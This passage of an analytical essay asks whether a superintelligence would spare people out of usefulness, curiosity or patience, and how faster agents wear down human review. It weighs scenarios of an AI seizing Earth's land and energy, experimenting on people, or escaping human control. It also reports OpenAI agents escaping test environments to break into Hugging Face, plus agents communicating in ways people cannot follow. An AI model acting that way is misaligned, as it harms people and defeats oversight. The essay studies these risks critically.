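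Critics reply that an AI may still value people's land and energy more than their work. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. For an AI that captured all the rest, leaving Earth its share would be like a man with $170 billion giving up $77. He observes that the billionaire Bernard Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks. Yudkowsky also doesn't expect people to earn the sunlight, because the AI could probably use it to produce more of what it values than they could.

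He adds that Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but that the land may have been worth more to the Europeans than the trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that the standard argument assumes both partners own themselves and can go back to supporting themselves if they don't like the terms. A conqueror can still divide up the work efficiently, but the conquered may have no alternative except death.

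People might also be free to trade and still earn too little to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which job but doesn't ensure that the job pays enough. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that both sides can gain from trade unequally. A reader of *What About The Horses* writes that raising a person to working age takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes perhaps 20 minutes. Raising the person takes about 500,000 times as long, so a person's small advantage at some task wouldn't make up for the expense.

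Salib and Goldstein's best answer is that war destroys some of what the winner hopes to gain, and the attacker might lose. Suppose a town's work is worth 100 units to an AI, and its land and energy would be worth 300 if the AI took them. An AI that cares only about these gains should trade if it expects to lose more than 200 units by attacking, and attack if it expects to lose less. Bostrom warns against relying on people's usefulness because the AI's behaviour could change at once if its expected losses fell, even if its goals stayed the same.

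If the AI also finds dealing with the townspeople tedious, and this lowers the value of trade by 10 units to 90, the threshold rises from 200 to 210. The tedium makes a difference only if the cost of conquest falls between those two figures. An AI that counted losing the townspeople as a loss of 1,000 units would leave them their land, even if it could take the land for nothing and found every conversation with them dull.

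## Would an AI's curiosity about people protect them?

Musk has also argued nearly the reverse of the boredom argument. In April 2023 he said he would build an AI that tries to understand the universe. He thought it would be unlikely to annihilate people, because they are an interesting part of the universe (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*).

Musk's computer might find people tiresome to talk to but still fascinating to watch, just as a biologist may spend her life watching ants without wishing she could talk to one. In that case, its boredom with conversation might do little harm.

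### From TruthGPT to the reserve

Musk launched xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, in July 2023. He wanted its AI to be "maximally curious", and told an online audience that humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together were probably less interesting than people (CMSWire). He preferred curiosity to programmed morality, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He offered the plan only as the best he could come up with, according to TechCentral.

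Musk gave the fullest version of his argument in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that understanding the universe requires minds, so an AI whose mission is to understand it should want more minds and more kinds of mind. He said it would also wonder where humanity will go, so it would want humanity to continue. Musk expects people to end up with less than 1 per cent of all intelligence and doesn't think they will be in charge. When Patel objected that people don't help chimpanzees to expand, Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected areas for them.

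In October 2026 Musk used the comparison again, telling the biographer Walter Isaacson that AI would watch people from a distance as people watch chimpanzees in a reserve. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) has a Chinese version of the interview. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports that by December he had a different reason for keeping people, which was that they are resilient and could serve as a safeguard if digital minds failed. An AI that followed this reasoning would protect people because they were useful, whether or not it found them interesting.

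Chimpanzees are not an encouraging example, because people find them fascinating and they are still endangered. Curiosity led Jane Goodall to sit quietly in a Tanzanian forest and watch them. But interest in chimpanzees also led American laboratories to infect captive ones with hepatitis for decades, because their bodies respond so much like human ones.

### More interesting than what?

When Musk argues that people are interesting, he usually compares them with rocks. He told Patel that Mars is rather boring because it has only rocks, while Earth has people. Patel asked whether humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk answered that most of what spreads through the galaxy will be robots, but many copies of one robot are not very interesting. He argued that eliminating humanity would yield only a tiny number of extra robots, and the AI would never see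 how humanity might have developed.

This is his best argument, because it considers what an AI would give up to keep people as well as how much they would interest it. An AI that already had the rest of the Sun's light might learn almost nothing more by taking Earth's tiny share, so even a mild interest in people could save them.

Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that an AI that wanted variety could just make its robots different from one another. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that a superintelligence might build other minds to study, but for almost any set of values the most fascinating ones would not be human.

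An AI may not want to leave people the whole Earth even if, as Musk could say, it has room for both them and its other research. Suppose watching all eight billion people is worth 100 units to it, watching a million people in one valley is worth 90, and using the rest of the planet for other research is worth 20. The AI does best by keeping only the people in the valley and using the rest of the planet for research, which gives it 110 units. Its curiosity would then save the species but only one person in 8,000.

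### The only known makers of a superintelligence

If people build a superintelligence, they will be the only beings known to have made one. Musk has long called humanity a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence, after the small program that starts a computer's main software. He used to mean this as a warning, but in October 2026 he described it as a possible success, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

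A superintelligence might well want to know how it came to exist. It might also want to estimate how often species around other stars build machines that it will one day meet. Human history would be its best evidence, since humans would be the only species it knew to have built such a machine.

But most of that evidence is in the past. A historian of the Apollo programme needs documents and interviews but doesn't need NASA to fly to the Moon again. A superintelligence could likewise copy the archives, scan the engineers' brains and have little further use for either. If Anyone Builds It concludes that an AI that valued people as historical relics would be horrible too, because it might keep them as preserved brains or as a file recording how their atoms were arranged. In the story of human survival that Yudkowsky and Soares find most plausible, distant aliens buy a copy of such a record and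 run digital people for their own purposes.

Comparing people to a bootloader is also odd for anyone who hopes that people will last, because a bootloader has nothing left to do once the main software is running.

### What happens to the people it studies

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Musk within days of the xAI launch, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this rarely ends well for the flies. He argued that a maximally curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

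Researchers learn less by watching people than by interfering with them. Someone who watches a city for fifty years may find that lonely people die younger without learning whether loneliness kills them or illness makes them lonely. The surest way to find out is to pick people at random and isolate them. Human researchers refrain because they care about the people or because ethics rules forbid it, and neither reason comes from curiosity. From 1932 to 1972, US government doctors followed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, to learn what the disease does when untreated. They withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment.

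Interest also tends to fade. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of extremely happy rats, but once they knew what happened, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Schmidhuber's curiosity reward similarly shrinks as predictions improve.

A faster mind would reach that point sooner. At 10,000 times human speed, Bostrom's emulation would read a book in three seconds and finish a library of 100 million books in under ten years. A hundred copies sharing the work would finish in five weeks. After that, it would depend on whatever people did next for new material, and it would experience 25 years of human life as 250,000 years.

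Musk himself doesn't find everyone equally interesting. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports that in December 2026 he compared many people to minor video game characters who have only a few lines. An AI that shared this opinion might protect only the people it found interesting.

In *One Thousand and One Nights*, Scheherazade stays alive by breaking off each night's story before the end, because the king wants to hear the rest. By the time she runs out of stories, he has grown to love her and spares her for good. His curiosity alone would have protected her only while she had more stories to tell.

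A curious AI might also be satisfied with studying only a few people. Suppose it studies a random sample to learn what share of people have some trait. The table gives the usual margin of error for a trait that half of people have, and the chance that the sample includes anyone with a trait found in one person in a million.

| People studied | Margin of error (percentage points) | Chance of including a one-in-a-million person |
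|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 0.003 | nearly 100% |

An AI could learn what people are generally like from 10,000 of them, and studying the other eight billion would add only about one percentage point of accuracy. An AI interested in rare people would need to keep far more.

A curious AI might prefer studying simulations to studying real people. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals as an inconvenience and run mostly crude simulations. He compares these to the city-building game SimCity, whose citizens are little more than sets of traffic preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that cared about truth above all would be lethal, because happy, free people are an inefficient way of producing truths (*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*).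 Simulations can be wrong, so the AI might want real people to check them against, but it wouldn't need billions.

An AI that did keep watching people might prefer that bad things happen to them, much as novelists give their characters wars and unhappy marriages to keep readers interested. Suppose a machine values surprise and watches a town where something terrible happens on one day in a hundred. Each day's news carries 0.08 bits of information on average. If disaster struck on half of all days, chosen at random, each day's news would carry a full bit, about 12 times as much. This is a version of the noisy-TV problem. A machine rewarded for learning would soon lose interest in random disasters because it couldn't learn to predict them, but it might still learn more from a town's first famine than from another good harvest.

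Musk told Isaacson that if people live in a simulation, whoever runs it will end it when it gets boring, so "the most important thing is just don't be boring" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'*). Being interesting might keep the simulation running, but people's lives could be interesting and still be terrible. Mowshowitz asks whether people would have a good time if an AI arranged their lives to be as interesting as possible to itself.

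Musk has also shown that someone can be curious about the future without needing it to go well. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but added that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

### Lives that people direct themselves

The best defence of Musk's idea is that some things can be studied only by leaving them alone. In the 1940s the zoologist Rudolf Schenkel watched wolves in a zoo and described a pack as a struggle for rank. Biologists who later followed wild wolves found that most packs are two parents and their offspring. Schenkel had learned how unrelated wolves behave when they cannot leave. In the same way, an AI that kept people in captivity would learn only how captive people behave. If it wanted to know how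 people run their own lives, it would have to let them do so without steering them.

People might also stay unpredictable for a very long time. They copy and provoke one another, and they change their minds when someone tells them what they are about to do. A person in 1600 who understood human nature perfectly could hardly have predicted jazz. A simulation might not help much, because small errors in its starting point could grow until its predictions were useless, as happens with weather forecasts after a couple of weeks. The AI could learn from a simulation what people might do, but it would have to wait to see what real people did. Waiting would be little trouble for a mind that can do other work in the meantime. A large population would also produce more of the rare people and events that a sample misses.

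Mowshowitz argues that an AI that wants to know where humanity will go could get its answer most easily by making sure humanity goes nowhere. This objection applies to an AI that wants to have the answer, but not to one that enjoys finding out, much as a keen reader wouldn't burn a novel halfway through to be certain how it ends. "Curiosity" can mean valuing either knowing or learning, and whether it would protect people depends largely on which of these the AI values.

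An AI could be curious about people and still not protect them. If it left them free in order to see what they did, its curiosity would give it a reason to deflect an asteroid that would kill everyone, but no reason to stop a plague that would kill half of them. How the survivors coped might be the most interesting thing it had seen for years. It would probably also limit people's freedom in some ways, since people who were free to do anything could try to switch it off.

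### Training the right kind of curiosity

Nobody knows how to give an AI one exact form of curiosity. Alexander imagines that xAI rewards an AI whenever it acts curious, until it uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. The AI passes every test, but several goals would produce the same behaviour. If it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, it may eventually prefer the solar system empty. If it is curious only about things that already exist, it may stop people from having children because they would complicate matters. If it values complexity as some formulas define it, it may replace people with random noise.

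*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum post, argues that instilling maximal curiosity would be about as hard as instilling human values. If so, Musk's plan gives up the better goal for one that is no easier to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would feel curiosity at all, since a chess program wins without feeling any will to win. It might do research only to serve its other goals, as Yudkowsky's paperclip machine would, and it would then study people only while that was useful.

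In one small-scale case in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after looking for ways to reach information outside, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk says he 'hopes AI is nice to us'* (2026). The agents may not have wanted the information for its own sake, but wanting it didn't make them respect the people whose systems held it.

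Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. An AI whose only goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey. But Musk told staff in August 2026 that people will inevitably lose control of AI, according to *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026). If he is right, nobody will be able to correct a mistake in the AI's curiosity later, so xAI has to choose correctly among all these versions the first time.

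Curiosity would protect people only if the AI valued watching real people lead their own lives more than anything else it could do with the Earth. It would have to refuse experiments that harmed them, however much it might learn, and keep refusing after people had stopped surprising it. It would also need to want their lives to go well, or it would study a plague without trying to stop it. An AI that wanted this and refused to harm people would have good reason to protect them even if it found them dull.

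## How would a gap in pace change relations between AI and people?

Even an AI that wished people well and never found them dull would have to either wait for their decisions or go ahead without them. Companies that use AI agents already face this choice, although today's models are far slower than the minds Musk and Bostrom imagine.

### People as the slow step

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A colleague usually reads each one and approves it or asks for corrections. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at the company. By April 2026, the average active developer had gone from 21 pull requests per month to 44. The company's total tripled,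 but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each had twice as many pull requests to review.

People reviewed 89 per cent of pull requests at the start and 68 per cent by the end, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers reviewed about 19 per cent at the start and 84 per cent by the end. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the rate of undone changes would not reveal code that works now and is hard to maintain later.

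All of this happened because people had more to read than they could manage and had software that would read it for them. It did not require the software to be impatient.

The incentive to take people out of a process grows as machines get faster. If an agent has to ask for approval ten times during a job, and a person takes two minutes to notice and answer each request, the approvals take twenty minutes in total, however fast the agent is.

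| Agent's own working time | Total time with approvals | Share spent waiting | Gain in speed from dropping approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 minutes | 25% | 1.3 times |
| 6 minutes | 26 minutes | 77% | 4.3 times |
| 36 seconds | 20.6 minutes | 97% | 34 times |

The person works at the same speed in every row. In the first row, a firm that keeps the approvals takes a third longer than a competitor that drops them, and in the last row it takes 34 times as long. The firm also pays for 20 minutes of somebody's time, however cheap the agent becomes.

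Approvals are still worth keeping if they prevent expensive mistakes. If they cost a firm $50 per job in wages and delay, and catch one serious mistake in every 100 jobs, they save the firm money when such a mistake would cost it more than $5,000. But if a mistake would cost the firm $2,000 and its customers $20,000, the firm would save money by dropping the approvals, even though the firm and its customers together would lose money.

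Some organisations have already taken opposite positions on whether people should review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes the software company StrongDM, which tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, requires human review of every change.

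People also hand over more decisions as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people used Claude Code up to early 2026. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 used it in over 40 per cent.

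Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic infers that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. That is plausible, but they may instead be giving Claude harder tasks that need more correction. On its interface for developers, the company found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex, perhaps because approving every step of a long job is impractical.

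Watching an agent works only if a person can follow what it is doing. Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is easy to follow. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, before falling somewhat. OpenAI reports that by June 2026, the heaviest users on its own staff of Codex, its coding agent, were running more than 60 hours of agent work per day across many agents at once. Someone who spent an eight-hour day only supervising that work would have less than eight minutes for each hour of it.

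At present, people are often the ones who get impatient with AI. In 17 per cent of the cases where people interrupted Claude, they did so because it was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

### Machines that deal with machines

Bostrom expected fast minds to interact mainly with one another, and a video from February 2025 seemed to show this starting to happen. In it, two AI voice agents discuss a hotel booking for a wedding. One mentions that it is an AI, the other suggests a better way to communicate, and both switch from English to rapid chirping like an old modem's.

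Two developers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, built this system, GibberLink, at an event run by the voice company ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* explains that they told both agents to switch from speech if they believed the other was an AI, but did not tell them that it was. *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the exact rule, which also required the other agent to agree. The agents therefore recognised each other on their own, but the developers had decided that they should then stop using speech.

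Starkov's stated reason was that generating human-like speech for another machine wastes computing power, money and time. An employee of ElevenLabs called the tones 80 per cent more efficient, without saying how he had measured this. The tones carry only around 8 to 16 characters of text per second, which is no faster than a brisk speaker, so any saving comes mainly from not having to produce and decode a voice. GibberLink shows that machines can do without speech when their designers want them to, but it isn't evidence that they find speech tedious.

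A person who overheard the tones could not understand them, but each device in the demonstration also showed parts of the conversation as text on its screen. Designers can let machines exchange messages in a form people can't follow and still show people what the messages say.

By contrast, nobody seems to have designed language models to favour text written by AI. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five models to recommend a product, a scientific paper or a film based on pairs of descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because models often favour the first option. People also made some of the choices, without knowing who had written what.

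| Item | Model that wrote the AI text | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

For products, people preferred the AI descriptions much less often than the models did, which suggests that the descriptions weren't simply better. But only 13 people took part, and Laurito and colleagues call the human figures preliminary.

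The models do not seem to have favoured their own writing. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Žatuchin (2026) reanalysed nearly 22,000 of these choices. After allowing for how attractive each model's text was to the others, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which is within the range of chance. Žatuchin, whose company sells measurements of how AI describes brands, calculates that the data would probably have revealed a bias of 3.4 points or more. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

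One explanation is familiarity. Žatuchin mentions research in which models gave higher scores to text they could predict more easily, regardless of who wrote it. This is nearly the opposite of boredom, since a mind that craved novelty should prefer less predictable text.

Speed played no part in these choices, because both descriptions arrived complete. But the bias could still marginalize people in an economy where machines make the choices. If the figures for GPT-4's product descriptions held in a real market, a seller who wrote her own advertisement would win 64 customers out of 100 against an AI-written one when people chose for themselves, and 11 when their assistants chose. To avoid this, she would have to pay for a good model to write to her customers' assistants, a cost Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax".

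### Hanson's fast bosses

Robin Hanson expects differences in speed to divide brain emulations (ems) from one another as well as from people. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that ems who often talk together would benefit from running at the same speed, so most would run at one of a few standard speeds. Those who dealt mainly with people would run close to human speed.

Leaders would run faster than their staff, partly because a faster mind can out-think its opponent in negotiations. One very fast em might even fill the top thousand management jobs in a large organisation. Its subordinates could speed up temporarily when they had to talk to it. Hanson expects fast ems to be richer and have higher status. When ems of different speeds met, the slower one would find it harder to hide its feelings.

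In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he predicts that ems would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to people, at least for a while. Living close together would shorten the delays in their conversations. At a thousand times human speed, an em that wants an answer within a tenth of a subjective second needs its partner to be within 15 kilometres, because signals cannot travel faster than light. At a million times human speed, the limit is 15 metres. Very fast minds might therefore find most other fast minds slow to reply, too.

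Ordinary people could not speed up for a meeting, so they would stay at the bottom of this hierarchy. A critical review on Econlib quotes Hanson's hope that they will become its "retirees". Older ems would retire to slower speeds, and an em that expected this would have a selfish reason to protect slow ems. But it would never become a biological human, so it could support a rule that protected retired ems and left people out. The reviewer also thinks Hanson's argument is much weaker than it looks.

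This forecast assumes minds that own property and care about status, as people do. A language model earns no wages, and the company that runs it sets its speed. But the point about negotiation does not depend on emulations. A woman haggling with an insurer's AI agent may face a system that can compare thousands of possible offers while she reads one. That speed would benefit the insurer even if the agent wanted nothing for itself.

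### Patience at almost no cost

A chat model can seem endlessly patient because it doesn't run between messages, so it loses nothing by waiting. Long replies also take it very little time.

This may help explain why chatbots often seem kinder than busy professionals. In a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues, health professionals compared replies from doctors and ChatGPT to 195 medical questions posted on a public forum. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's reply in 79 per cent of comparisons and rated 45 per cent of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5 per cent of the doctors'.

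ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52. A doctor who types 40 words per minute would need over five minutes to write 211 words, while a model that produces 50 tokens per second needs less than six seconds. Some of what looked like greater empathy may therefore have come from having more time. The raters were professionals reading the replies of strangers, so the study didn't measure how the patients felt.

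People care who is being patient with them. In a study by Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025), people found AI-written replies more empathetic when they believed a human had written them. One possible reason is that human patience takes time and effort. A wife who answers her husband's question for the tenth time in an hour gives up part of her evening, which is evidence of how much he matters to her. A chatbot could answer the hundredth time as warmly as the first, which might give her some badly needed rest, but its patience would not be evidence that it cared about him.

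Someone who gets used to a partner like this might become less patient with people. The nearest evidence comes from programmers. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company, and asked some of those who were already working before AI wrote much code what had changed. Of these, 53 per cent agreed that they had less patience and focus for reviewing code, and 62 per cent agreed that reviewing felt less like a chance to mentor the author. In each case, 19 per cent disagreed. One developer said that "a switch flipped" and they no longer had the patience to read line by line.

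These developers had lost patience with a task, which differs somewhat from losing patience with colleagues. Thirty-one per cent said they felt disrespected by authors less often than before, while 22 per cent said they felt it more often. Authors also seemed to take criticism less personally, perhaps because they felt less attached to code that an AI had written.

Overwork probably explains their impatience better than exposure to patient machines does, since 56 per cent found it harder than before to keep up with the volume of reviews. To separate the two, researchers could give people a patient AI assistant for several months without changing their workload, then measure how soon they interrupt a slow speaker compared with people without one.

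### What would help?

Musk's remedy is to connect brains to computers. In a 2018 interview with Axios, he said that Neuralink's long-term aim was a "symbiosis" with AI, and that this should give ordinary people access to digital intelligence that governments and large companies might otherwise keep to themselves. He also said that phones and computers already serve as an extra layer of the mind.

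An implant would speed up communication but not thought. A reviewer who needs ten minutes to understand a piece of code and 30 seconds to write a comment would therefore save at most 5 per cent of her time. A person merged with a machine could act much faster only by letting the digital part make more of the decisions, and the biological part would then be the slow step. Musk's aim of wider access concerns who controls the AI, so it could be worthwhile even if nobody's thinking sped up.

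Eric Jang, who works for the robot maker 1X, has almost the opposite complaint. In *Ultra Instinct*, he argues that today's assistants react too slowly for people, who have to take turns and wait as if on a bad phone line. He wants systems that respond within a tenth of a second. Such an assistant could nod while someone is talking, notice from their face that they want to interrupt, or open a door as they approach.

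This would make machines easier to live with, but it wouldn't help people check 60 hours of agent work. It could also give machines more influence over people. Jang imagines a car whose AI argues politics with its passenger and can tell from his face whether he is following the argument or nodding politely. A system that adjusts its approach to someone's expression ten times per second could be very good at listening or at persuading, depending on what its owner wants.

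Summaries save people time more directly. A model that writes 50 tokens per second produces about 135,000 words in an hour, which would take a fast reader more than five and a half hours. A 500-word summary takes a little over a minute to read, but it leaves out more than 99 per cent of the text, and the machine usually selects what stays in.

The reader could check the work herself by sampling. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 changes, and ten contain a serious fault that the summary doesn't mention. If she reads 20 changes at random, she has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. She would have to read about 200 to raise that chance to roughly 90 per cent.

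AI has not yet solved this problem for programmers. Most respondents in Newman and colleagues' study thought AI had made their reviews better and faster, yet those who used it found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't. The tools are not necessarily the cause, since overloaded reviewers may be the ones who turn to AI. Developers found it most helpful to give reviewers more support or to move work back to whoever wrote the code, for example by having them check and correct it before anyone else read it. This doesn't make reviewers faster, but it makes others take their time into account.

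Developers can also train an AI to consult people. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In 35 per cent of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. This training makes an agent less likely to guess what people want because asking would take too long. But it also makes the agent wait for people more often, so a competitor could sell a faster agent by training it to ask less.

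An agent could save its questions for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimates that these made up only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its developer interface. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would need about eight decisions a day from a person, which is manageable however much faster the agent is. The estimate relies on Claude's own judgement of which actions can be undone. Pausing only before irreversible actions would also miss damage that builds up through reversible steps, such as hundreds of small changes that eventually make a program impossible for anyone to understand.
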